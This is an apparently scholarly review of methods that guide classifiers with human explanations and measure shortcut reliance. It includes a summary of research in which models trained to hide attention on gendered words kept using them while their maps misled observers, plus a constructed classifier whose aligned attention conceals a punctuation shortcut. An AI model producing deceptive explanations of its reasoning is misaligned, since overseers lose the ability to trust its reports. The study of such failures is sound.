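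Results on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, are less encouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that edited examples helped no more than a similar number of ordinary new ones, and sometimes made models less robust on difficult cases. There is therefore little reason to edit old examples if writing new ones takes about as long.

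Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced the problem to relevant features that editors leave unchanged. Suppose a picture caption mentions two children eating pizza, and the model must judge whether the statement "The two children are eating something" is true. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors always change the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, as "horror" does in the film reviews. The model then learns to ignore the number, although it is real evidence.

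Joshi and He analyzed this in a linear model. Its relevant features have an average of μ for one label and −μ for the other, and its shortcut features follow the same pattern in the training data but not in the test data. If the edits shift all the relevant features to the other label's average, the model learns to give the shortcut features zero weight. If they shift only some, the model can't distinguish the remaining relevant features from shortcuts. When features have unit variance and the relevant and shortcut signals are equally strong, incomplete edits do more harm than good if the edited features account for less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77 percent, of the squared length of μ.

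Real edits produced the same pattern. Joshi and He trained one model on edits that inserted words and another on the same number of ordinary examples. The first model was more accurate on new insertions (79.3 percent against 74.9) but less accurate on examples where editors had added or removed a negation (55.0 percent against 69.3). Training on all types of edits together improved accuracy on a different dataset only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. It also gave no advantage to RoBERTa, which was trained on more text than BERT and reached 70.0 percent with the edits and 73.8 percent with ordinary data.

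Editing can also strengthen a shortcut. People often create a contradiction by inserting "not", so negation words predicted contradiction even better in the edited data than in the original. On test examples with a negation but no contradiction, training on edits lowered accuracy from 63.3 to 55.7 percent.

More varied rewrites might help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely than human editors making minimal changes. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new sources, and in some settings it worked better than training on the human edits.

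### Varying the irrelevant features

A counterfactual edit changes the relevant part of an example and its label. One can also change the irrelevant part and keep the label. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, started from the same annotation as the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, a mask over the irrelevant features. They trained the model to give the correct answer even under the most damaging change to those features:

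loss = ℓ( f(x), y ) + α · max ℓ( f(x + ε ⊙ m), y )

Here ℓ is the classification loss, m is 1 at irrelevant features and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The maximum runs over all changes ε whose entries lie between −κ and κ. For the picture of a cow on grass, m restricts the change to the grass.

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried several approximations. One takes gradient steps that increase the loss until it finds a damaging change. Another passes a range of pixel values through the network at once and calculates a guaranteed bound on the loss, but it scales poorly to large networks. The simplest averages the loss over random noise.

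Heo and colleagues argue that a gradient penalty works only if the model is also very smooth, because gradients describe only the response to small changes. In a demonstration with one relevant and one irrelevant feature, the penalty made the classifier ignore the irrelevant feature very close to each training point. Between those points the decision boundary curved, so a large change in the irrelevant feature could still change the classifier's prediction. The boundary straightened only after the researchers added a strong penalty on large parameters, which smooths the whole function.

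They proved a version of this for Gaussian processes, a class of models in which a prior controls how sharply functions tend to bend. Call that sharpness s (formally, the expected inverse square of the length scale). If the gradient for the irrelevant feature is exactly zero at every training point and the feature then changes by δ, the output still changes by at least an amount proportional to s · δ. Engineers can reduce this minimum only by making s small. Neural networks have no separate smoothness setting for each input, so a small s also flattens the response to relevant features and can reduce accuracy.

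With perturbation training, the change in the output is at most 2 · C · s · δₘₐₓ · fₘₐₓ, where δₘₐₓ is the largest possible change in the irrelevant feature and fₘₐₓ is the largest output. C is the greatest distance, along the irrelevant feature, between any possible input and the nearest input on which the model has a low loss. More thorough training reduces C, and when C = 0 the output cannot change, whatever the value of s. The proofs cover only two input features, and the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

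Perturbation training works less well when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose D irrelevant features each reveal the label exactly, and one relevant feature reveals it with noise of variance 1/K. A linear model trained with random noise on the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, the weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.01 for a thousand, because the noise averages out across the thousand features and together they still reveal the label.

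Heo and colleagues therefore also combined perturbations with the gradient penalty. The table shows each model's percent accuracy on its worst group of test images, using the gradient-step search for damaging changes.

| Training | Digits beside a colour patch | Leaves, healthy or infected | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
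| Perturbations | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The colour patch beside each digit revealed the correct label in training but indicated a wrong one in the test. Measurements on these images help explain why the combination worked so well. Training with the gradient penalty made the gradients at the patch tiny, but it also shrank those at the digit, so the patch gradients were still about 26 percent as large as the digit gradients. Training with guaranteed bounds left much larger gradients at the patch, but they were only 5 percent as large as those at the digit.

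Heo and colleagues had no leaf photographs from outside the laboratory, so they filled the backgrounds of the test images with a single colour. This test favours any method that reduces reliance on the background.

About half of the photos of benign skin lesions contained a coloured patch, and models trained the ordinary way used it as a sign that a lesion was harmless. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9 to 67.1 percent, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6 to 63.2 percent. The combined method reached 69.6 percent on benign lesions without a patch and 70.4 percent on cancers. All these methods reduced reliance on the patch, but models trained with them missed more cancers than those trained the ordinary way.

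### Predicting or selecting the rationale

Engineers can also have the model predict the rationale. In the simplest design, one network learns to output both a label for the text and a mark for each word. This encourages the shared layers to represent what people consider relevant, but the label output may still rely on something else.

In a stricter design, which Lei and colleagues proposed in 2016, an extractor reads the whole text and selects words as the rationale, and a separate predictor then receives only those words. If the extractor drops "minimum wage", the predictor cannot use the phrase. But because the extractor reads the whole text, its choice of words can still encode the answer. For instance, it could keep a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

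Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, trained the extractor on human rationales, with this loss for a text of L tokens:

total loss = classification loss + (λ/L) · Σᵢ cross-entropy( aᵢ, âᵢ )

Here aᵢ is 1 if the annotator marked token i and 0 otherwise, and âᵢ is the extractor's choice. The model did worse than an ordinary BERT on questions about short passages (67.0 against 68.1 percent) and on natural language inference (87.8 against 89.7 percent), but slightly better on fact-checking (90.7 against 90.2 percent).

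The human rationales did contain useful information, since the ordinary BERT's accuracy rose from 68 to 74 percent when Carton and colleagues gave it only the marked sentences of a passage. They then tested which errors in the rationales mattered. The advantage disappeared when they deleted about 40 percent of the marked words, but adding as many irrelevant words as the rationale contained did much less harm. The loss above penalises both errors equally, so training a model to match the rationales as closely as possible is not the best way to improve its accuracy.

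Carton and colleagues therefore gave marked words more weight in the loss, had the extractor choose whole sentences, and let the predictor read the full text with tags on the selected words. Accuracy on the passage questions rose to 71.2 percent. The extractor found 78 percent of the marked words, up from 53 percent, but the share of its selections that were marked rose only from 42 to 45 percent. In natural language inference, the best model was more accurate than the standard extractor and found more of the marked words, but it also selected more unmarked ones.

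The gains over ordinary BERT were smaller on the other two tasks, at 1.3 points for fact-checking and a statistically insignificant 0.4 for natural language inference. Carton and colleagues picked the best of up to 72 variants per dataset, which may exaggerate small gains. The test examples also came from the same datasets as the training examples. Tagging also loses the main advantage of selecting first, because the predictor can again use any word in the text.

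The way a rationale is highlighted can also reveal the label. Annotators of the inference dataset had different highlighting instructions for different labels, which is probably why a BERT model trained on these rationales reached almost 100 percent accuracy from the highlighted words.

### Matching human judgments of similarity

People can also indicate what matters by comparing whole images instead of marking parts of them. Most people shown a cow, a horse and a bicycle would pick the bicycle as the odd one out, which implies that being an animal matters more than background or colour. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used such choices to reorganise the vectors that represent images in vision models.

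They began with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices, which 12,340 people had made among photographs of 1,854 objects. A model's choice follows from the dot products between its image vectors. If the dot product is 2 for the cow and the horse and 0 for each of the other pairs, the softmax gives a probability of e² ÷ (e² + 2) ≈ 0.79 that the cow and the horse belong together. The method then has three steps:

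1. A large vision model becomes the teacher. Training fits a matrix W and a vector b that change each image vector x into Wx + b, so that the resulting probabilities match those estimated for people. A penalty keeps W close to a simple rescaling, which preserves most of what the teacher already represents.
2. The teacher makes odd-one-out judgments for new sets of three photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images.
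3. Other vision models, the students, train on the teacher's probabilities with a KL divergence loss.

One ordinary classifier placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of plants and fruit because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After alignment, it placed them closer to other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested the student models on four benchmarks where the training and test images of a category show different subtypes, and alignment improved accuracy for every model on every benchmark. On photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. When the models had only one labelled example per category, alignment helped in 32 of 40 comparisons.

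These broad improvements do not show that alignment removes a particular shortcut. Similarity judgments concern objects in general, so training on them cannot teach a model to ignore a coloured patch beside a skin lesion. Forcing a model to match them can also destroy useful information. According to the overview in *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), simple transformations towards human similarity judgments made earlier models worse at other tasks, and researchers avoided this by preserving the similarities among closely related images.

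Similarity also depends on context. Among a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, the dog seems the odd one out if vehicles matter, and the canoe if animals do. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) added a reference picture, such as a deer, that determines how much weight each aspect of the images receives. This improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15 percent, even for models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already aligned. The experiment did not measure accuracy on new data.

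*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares nine aligned models with their original versions. The aligned versions matched people's odd-one-out choices 57.9 percent of the time, up from 48.0 percent, and better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. But human judgments may not be necessary for a good match. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), networks learned to sort images into 2 to 64 broad classes derived computationally from other models or from raw pixels. The best of these networks matched human similarity judgments more closely than any other network in the comparison.

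A vision model can match people's similarity judgments without attending to the same image regions. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examines how each kind of match relates to how easily people can understand a model's internal features. Agreement with people on broad similarities correlated strongly with ease of understanding, but overlap with the regions people attend to did not correlate significantly. The reported correlations and p-values imply a sample of only about six models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship between overlap and ease of understanding.

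### Training without relevance marks

Relevance marks are worth collecting only if they improve on methods that do without them, such as group reweighting. Suppose a dataset has 950 pictures of cows on grass and 50 of cows on sand. A classifier that relies on grass gets only 5 percent of the cows wrong. If each cow on sand counts 19 times as much, the two groups have equal weight and the classifier's weighted error on cows rises to 50 percent, so training pushes it strongly towards another rule. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) goes further and minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

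Someone still has to know the shortcut and record which group each picture belongs to, but one label per picture takes much less work than a mask. The data must also include enough pictures in which the shortcut fails. If every cow stands on grass, there are no counterexamples to give more weight, whereas a mask over the grass still provides information. Heo and colleagues suggest that such counterexamples may be missing in medical imaging.

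In Heo and colleagues' experiments, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 28.1 percent on digits, 58.0 percent on leaves and 58.5 percent on skin lesions. It beat ordinary training each time but scored below the gradient penalty and far below the combined method. However, they defined the digit and leaf groups by label alone, which doesn't separate images where the shortcut works from images where it fails. The skin-lesion groups did separate images with a patch from images without one. On skin lesions, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was within two points of the gradient penalty's, although its average accuracy was about ten points lower.

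Last-layer retraining needs even less computation. Engineers train a network normally, freeze everything except its final layer, and retrain that layer on a dataset with balanced groups. The method assumes that the earlier layers have already learned to detect the cow as well as the grass, and that the final layer merely gives the grass too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued for it in a 2022 paper, *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. If they are right, a model may be able to learn the relevant features without human marks and need only a small balanced dataset to use them properly.

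Even an explanation loss can work without human marks if the training data comes from several known sources. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, blended two pictures of the same kind of animal from different camera locations. They required the attribution map of the blended picture to equal the same blend of the two original pictures' maps. A background that occurs at only one location makes this requirement harder to meet, so the loss favours features that the locations share. A map that gave every pixel the same score would also meet the requirement, so a second penalty keeps the maps sparse.

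Li and colleagues tested each model on a camera location that was absent from its training data. Average accuracy rose from 46.1 percent with ordinary training to 53.0 percent. On a second dataset, with five object categories from four sources, it rose from 77.5 to 79.5 percent.

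## Why an aligned attention map can leave the reasoning unchanged

A hypothetical example shows how a classifier can satisfy an explanation loss perfectly and still answer from a shortcut. Suppose that in a set of film reviews, every positive one ends with an exclamation mark and every negative one with a full stop. A two-layer transformer has to classify "The film was good!", and the annotator has marked "good" as relevant.

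Each token's vector holds two numbers, one for sentiment and one for punctuation. "Good" starts as (1, 0), "bad" as (−1, 0), the exclamation mark as (0, 1), the full stop as (0, −1) and every other token as (0, 0). The model then takes three steps:

1. In the lower layer, the sentiment word puts all its attention on the final punctuation mark and adds that mark's vector to its own. The vector at "good" becomes (1, 1).
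2. In the top layer, the classification token puts all its attention on the sentiment word and copies its vector.
3. The output adds the sentiment number to three times the punctuation number. A total above zero means "positive".

"The film was good!" scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the model correctly calls it positive. With a full stop instead, the same words score 1 − 3 = −2, and the model calls the review negative. "The film was bad!" scores 2, so the model calls it positive. The punctuation decides every answer, yet the top layer's attention is 1 on "good" and 0 everywhere else. This matches the annotator's marks, so the explanation loss is zero. Every training review gets the right label, so the classification loss is also close to zero, and training has almost nothing left to correct.

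Other attribution methods would reveal the cue. Multiplying each input number by its gradient gives the exclamation mark a score of 3 and "good" a score of 1. Attention rollout, which also includes the lower layer, gives the two tokens equal scores.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Well before anyone tested alignment in this way, researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied mainly BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with an attention layer on top. They expected that if attention faithfully explained a prediction, it would agree with other measures of importance, and a different pattern of attention would lead to a different prediction. They found that neither was consistently true.

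Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.4 on sentences from film reviews, but only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the values rose to 0.69 and about 0.65. This fits the copied-cue example, since attention to a word is more informative when that word's vector contains nothing from its neighbours. Jain and Wallace also suspected that information from neighbouring words lowered the agreement.

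They then kept the rest of each trained model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without noticeably changing the output. They often succeeded. In one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Detecting diabetes in hospital records was an exception. A few words probably decide the positive cases in that task, and moving attention away from them changed the answer.

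Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned along with all its others. Jain and Wallace replaced those weights directly, separately for each text, so they did not show that any actual model would produce the alternatives. An average review in one of the datasets has 179 tokens, and unsurprisingly, many ways of weighting 179 vectors lead to the same single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be informative without being the only possible one.

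They therefore set a harder test, training a whole second model to imitate the first model's predictions while attending as differently as possible from it. On IMDb film reviews, the second model's attention was very different, but its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. According to *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the same procedure failed to produce different attention on question answering and natural language inference, so the result may depend on the task.

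The substitute weights were also less useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave various sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On IMDb, the network scored 0.905 with the original model's attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training evidently puts information about word importance into attention. They concluded that the answer to the dispute depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and they advised caution to anyone seeking the one true account of a model's decision.

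Alignment needs the faithful kind, because its purpose is to change what the model depends on. The most relevant experiment in the dispute is therefore the one by Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, who changed attention through training. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the classification loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − a)

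Here a is the total attention on the forbidden words. The penalty is 0.69λ at a = 0.5 and falls to zero as a does. An engineer who sincerely wanted a model to stop using those words could add the same term.

In one task, a program had labelled short biographies as male or female only by their pronouns. A BiLSTM reached 63.3 percent accuracy with the pronouns hidden. With them visible, it reached 100 percent and put 96.8 percent of its attention on them. After training with the penalty, it put almost none of its attention on the pronouns, and its accuracy was still 100 percent. In a second task, distinguishing surgeons from other physicians, attention to gendered words fell from 50.3 to 0.08 percent while accuracy stayed at 96.4 percent. People who saw attention maps like these concluded that the model was not using gender.

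Pruthi and colleagues found that the models kept the information in several ways. In recurrent networks it moved to neighbouring positions, much as it moves to the punctuation in the constructed example. When the researchers prevented this, the vectors at the forbidden words tended to grow longer, which can offset a small attention weight. A weight of 0.01 on a vector a hundred times as long contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the original. Accuracy sometimes fell, however. The BiLSTM's dropped from 76.9 to 60.6 percent when the forbidden words were an entire film review, followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia.

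### A test with attribution methods that training did not target

Pruthi and colleagues set out to produce misleading maps, whereas Ferreira and colleagues tested whether well-meant alignment also produces them. They trained a transformer on about 6,900 sentences from film reviews, with rationales that a program had derived from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases. They repeated each kind of training with 15 random seeds and tested the classifiers on four other collections: long film reviews, IMDb, Yelp and Amazon.

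They guided one map at a time but examined six. Top-layer attention is a local method, since it describes a single layer. The other five are global and trace the output back to the input words. One is attention rollout, and the rest are:

- Input × gradient multiplies each input number by its gradient.
- ALTI also follows information from layer to layer, but it takes the value vectors into account as well as the attention weights.
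- DecompX splits each token's vector into the parts that came from each input word and carries those parts through every component of the network. The researchers used it both with and without the final classification head.

ALTI and the two versions of DecompX were the most faithful of the six methods in deletion tests, so they are the best available check on what the model uses.

The table gives each map's agreement with the rationales on held-out sentences from the same source. Agreement is measured by AUC, the percentage chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random scores would give 50. The last column is the mean F1 score over the four other collections. "Joint" training uses a fixed λ, which "capped" training replaces with a strict cap on the explanation loss.

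| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | DecompX with head | F1 on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 91.0 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 58.6 | 90.9 |
| Joint, input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 58.0 | 90.4 |
| Capped, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 57.6 | 89.8 |
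| Capped, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 76.9 | 88.1 |
| Capped, input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 61.3 | 82.0 |

Joint training on attention raised the guided map's agreement from 35.6 to 78.6, but agreement measured by DecompX with the classification head did not change. Agreement measured by ALTI rose from 59.0 to 64.5. Ferreira and colleagues examined each layer and found that agreement had improved only at the top. They concluded that the model can keep using unmarked words in lower layers, where the explanation loss does not detect it. The cap raised attention agreement to 87.6, but the DecompX result still did not change.

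Joint training nevertheless improved the average score on new sources from 90.1 to 91.0. On the long film reviews, the mean rose from 91.0 to 93.1 and the standard deviation across seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4, so part of the benefit came from having fewer bad runs. The models probably did not improve by relying more on the marked words, because guiding rollout produced almost the same gain while hardly changing any of the maps. Across individual models, agreement with the rationales also did not predict performance on new sources.

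Ferreira and colleagues inferred reliance from attribution maps rather than planting a shortcut and measuring its effect. They also tested only one pre-trained model on one task. Kamp and colleagues tested attention supervision on six datasets and four models, including BERT and the GPT-style model Pythia. Supervision sometimes helped on unfamiliar topics, notably for BERT, but its effect varied by task and model. Rationales that were more sufficient on their own did not bring larger gains.

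### Why global guidance changed the model and cost accuracy

The model can match the rationale on a local map by changing only how much the last layer attends to each position, whatever the lower layers have copied into those positions. In the constructed example, a loss on rollout would penalise the sentiment word's attention to the exclamation mark in the lower layer, so the model would have to stop copying information from the exclamation mark into the sentiment word's position.

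The same difference appears in the derivatives used in training. Rollout at layer 12 depends on rollout at layer 11, which depends on rollout at layer 10, and so on down through the lower layers. Its derivative therefore has a term that passes directly through the attention weights of every lower layer. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the derivative of top-layer attention has no such term. A loss on top-layer attention can still change the lower layers, but only through the vectors they pass to the top layer.

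This also explains why joint training on rollout achieved so little. The researchers had chosen λ by classification loss, and a good match with the rationales would have worsened classification. The explanation loss stopped at 0.064, twice the 0.032 the model could reach when trained on that loss alone. When attention was the guided map, the explanation loss reached 0.040, against a minimum of 0.030. As λ rose towards 100, both explanation losses approached their minimums, but classification loss also rose, and more so with rollout.

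The cap prevented this. With rollout as the guided map, every other map moved towards the rationales, and the score for DecompX with the head rose from 58.5 to 76.9. But the F1 score fell to 88.1 on other sources and from 94.4 to 91.1 on test sentences from the original source. Capped training on input × gradient did even worse, partly because it was unstable, with a standard deviation of 15 points on the long film reviews.

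The loss most likely occurs because the unmarked words contain useful evidence. A "but" or "hardly" can reverse the meaning of a marked phrase, and a model allowed to use little besides the marked words loses that information. Kamp and colleagues found that BERT generally became less confident in the right answer when given only the marked words, although deleting words may itself account for some of that drop. Because rollout ignores the value vectors, forcing it to match the marked words can also block attention that was harmless or helpful.

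### When a plausible map goes with a correct answer

If a model's attention map can match people's without the model reasoning as they do, agreement with people should be a poor guide to accuracy unless the map is also faithful. Ying and colleagues tested this on models that answer questions about computer-generated scenes. Across models, the correlation between the average plausibility of a model's maps (how well they agree with people) and its accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19.

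They then divided 4 million individual predictions into three groups by how faithful the map was, as measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Among the least faithful maps, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy. Among the most faithful, the fitted chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5 percent for the least plausible maps to about 90 percent for the most plausible.

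A person who sees a sensible heatmap learns little about whether the answer is right unless they have separate evidence that the heatmap is faithful. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. Easy questions, for instance, might produce both clear maps and correct answers without either causing the other.

Their training experiments support the same conclusion. The model trained with all the VisFIS objectives was the most accurate, but the rank correlation between its maps and the human importance scores was 0.23, lower than the 0.29 of a model trained on labels alone. Training only for agreement between gradients and human scores raised the correlation to 0.37 but improved accuracy less. Plausibility and faithfulness scores were no more useful for predicting out-of-distribution accuracy than the scores on altered pictures had been. The researchers also tried supervising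 attention weights but stopped when early experiments suggested that it was ineffective.

### Which penalties shrink a shortcut's weight

In a linear model, a feature's weight is exactly how much the output depends on it, so a map of the weights shows what the model relies on. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied penalties in this setting and found that they can still favour a shortcut. Their models take known causes of the label, unknown causes and shortcuts as inputs. A pre-trained network supplies the unknown causes and the shortcuts mixed together, so a general penalty falls on both.

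An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, which encourages the model to use few features. Suppose the label is the sum of two causes, and one shortcut happens to equal that sum throughout the training data. Using the causes takes two weights of 1, for a penalty of 2, while using the shortcut takes one weight of 1, for a penalty of 1, so a model trained with L1 uses the shortcut. EYE regularisation, which combines L1 with a term that favours the known causes, doesn't guarantee that the model will use the causes either.

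An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, which favors spreading them over correlated features. In the same example, it gives each cause a weight of about 1/3 and the shortcut about 2/3. L2 can increase an individual weight, as a small calculation shows. Hong and colleagues state that it can never increase a shortcut's weight, but their proof establishes only that certain combinations of the weights shrink. In the calculation, the label equals a single cause, the shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with that cause in training, and both have a variance of 1. The last column is the mean squared error on new data in which the shortcut is unrelated to the cause.

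| Penalty | Weight of the cause | Weight of the shortcut | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 on both, strength 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.126 |
| Strength 0.1 on the cause, 100 on the shortcut | 0.908 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

L2 moved weight from the cause to the shortcut because it had no information to distinguish them. In one of Hong and colleagues' own experiments, L2 also made the model depend more on the shortcut, which was correlated with unknown causes.

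The last row imitates causal effect regularisation, which penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the label. It was the only method that worked in all three of the researchers' synthetic settings. But for those experiments they set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other effect to 1, which effectively identified the shortcut in advance. With poor estimates, the method could suppress the wrong features.

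In a linear model, a squared penalty on the shortcut's weight alone can never increase the size of that weight. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues reduces to this case because a linear model's gradient with respect to a feature is that feature's weight. A person who marks the shortcut as irrelevant identifies which weight to penalize, information that L1 and L2 penalties lack.

The penalty also shrinks the weights of causal features whenever it covers them, as the weights of 0.725 and 0.908 show. Hong and colleagues ran an experiment on natural language inference, using training data in which negation words always appeared with contradictions. Penalties stronger than 0.01 made the model rely less on those words but also made its predictions worse.

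When the shortcut was correlated only with known causes, every penalty worked in the linear model, but the same penalties were not effective on the first layer of a small neural network. This may be because later layers can amplify a small weight from the first.

### What theory guarantees about explanation constraints

There is also a positive theory, with conditions that help to explain these failures. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, treat a human explanation as a restriction on which models training may choose. A constraint might require the gradient at a background pixel to be near zero. People specify such constraints for k examples and supply labels for n examples. Among the models that satisfy the constraints on the k examples, training picks the model h with the fewest errors on the n labels. With probability at least 1 − δ,

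error(h) ≤ error(h*) + 2R + 2√( ln(4/δ) / 2n )

Here h* is the best model that meets a slightly stricter version of the constraints. R is the Rademacher complexity of the models that meet a slightly looser version, which measures how well such models can fit random labels. If a class of models can fit almost anything, R is large and training error is reliable only with many labels. Constraints reduce R by excluding models, but they can increase error(h*) by excluding good ones. They improve the bound only if the reduction in R lowers it by more than the increase in error(h*) raises it.

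Pukdee and colleagues calculated the reduction for linear models whose weights must lie within an angle τ of a known direction. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere with many dimensions, the bound on R is multiplied by about sin τ. At τ = 0.1 radians, the bound falls to roughly a tenth of its size, as it would with a hundred times as many labels. For a network with one hidden layer of m units and output weights of total size at most B, the constraint keeps the gradient within τ of a reference network's gradient almost everywhere. The bound is then tighter than the standard one if τ is below 2B/(3m).

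Across the experiments, constraints helped most when labels were scarce. On Yelp reviews, approximate gradients taken from crude rules, such as one that checks for the word "delicious", still improved accuracy. The training method alternated between fitting the labels and moving the model towards the constraints. In a test with a small neural network, simply adding an explanation loss did not make the model satisfy the constraints as well on new data.

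The guarantee depends on three conditions:

- The test data comes from the same distribution as the training data.
- Satisfying the constraints on the k annotated examples carries over to new ones. The slack in the bound covers this, and it shrinks as k grows, provided that the constraints are simple enough to learn.
- At least one accurate model satisfies the constraints.

The classifier that copies punctuation meets all three conditions if the constraint applies only to top-layer attention. It satisfies the constraint on every review and makes no errors as long as the exclamation marks keep their meaning. The theorem therefore holds for this classifier but doesn't protect it against errors when the punctuation changes. Requiring a zero gradient at the punctuation mark would exclude the classifier, because its gradient there is 3. Capped training on rollout may have failed to meet the third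 condition, since forcing a close match with incomplete rationales can rule out the most accurate models.

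## Experiments with planted shortcuts

The punctuation-copying classifier is a constructed example. Researchers can rarely tell from natural data how often real networks behave like it, because nobody has a full list of the cues that happen to predict the label. They therefore plant a shortcut by adding a cue to the training examples, such as a grey square whose shade depends on the digit in the picture. They train one model on labels alone and another with human rationales as well. In the test data, they assign the cue at random or make it indicate a wrong label, and keep everything else the same.

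Because only the planted cue changes, the drop in accuracy measures how much a model relied on it. The experimenter also knows exactly which pixels to mark as irrelevant, so careless annotation can't explain a failure to remove the shortcut through training.

Success with a planted shortcut is weaker evidence that a method will work on ordinary data, where annotators may not notice the shortcut at all. Planted cues also tend to be simple and to stay in one place. Tao and Shokri (2025) point out in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that engineers who know about a cue as distinct as a grey square can often just remove it from the training data.

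### Decoy digits

Ross and colleagues introduced the best-known planted shortcut in 2017. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, on which their network reached 96 percent test accuracy before they altered the pictures. They added a 4-by-4-pixel grey square to a random corner of every picture. In the training pictures, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 3 had a shade of 180 and a 7 had a shade of 80. In the test pictures, the shade was random.

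The network now reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the training pictures but only 55 percent on the test pictures. When Ross and colleagues penalised the gradients at the squares, test accuracy returned to the level of the network trained on plain digits. Their method for unknown shortcuts penalises the inputs the previous network was most sensitive to. It also recovered that accuracy after one round, without human marks.

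They found the same pattern in tabular data. They added iris flower measurements to breast tumour measurements, so that the type of flower also revealed the type of tumour. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered accuracy from 92 to 81 percent without the penalty, but barely changed it with the penalty.

These cues are easy to separate from the real evidence because the square never covers the digit and the flower measurements have their own columns. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, compared the decoy squares with a colour cue that occupies the same pixels as the digit. They gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. The table shows test accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 10.

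| Training | Grey square in a corner | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 60.1 | 0.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 99.0 | 0.2 |
| Expected gradients (a smoother gradient map) | 97.8 | 10.0 |
| CDEP | 97.2 | 31.0 |

The network trained on labels alone did far worse than guessing on the coloured digits because it relied on colour, and each colour indicated the wrong digit. The gradient penalty, which had worked almost perfectly on the squares, made no difference. With expected gradients, accuracy reached 10 percent only when the penalty was so strong that the network predicted the same digit for every picture.

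CDEP, the method of Rieger and colleagues, splits a network's output into the contributions of a chosen group of inputs and of everything else. A single pixel carries colour but no shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels but not those of larger groups. This reduced the network's reliance on colour, but it still scored only 31 percent on a task that networks otherwise solve almost perfectly.

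Rieger and colleagues also planted words in film reviews, as Herrewijnen and colleagues later planted punctuation marks. When every positive training sentence contained "text" and every negative one contained "video", an ordinary network reached 56.6 percent accuracy on unbiased sentences, and CDEP raised this to 75.4 percent. When the cues were "the" and "a", CDEP raised accuracy from 57.8 to 68.2 percent.

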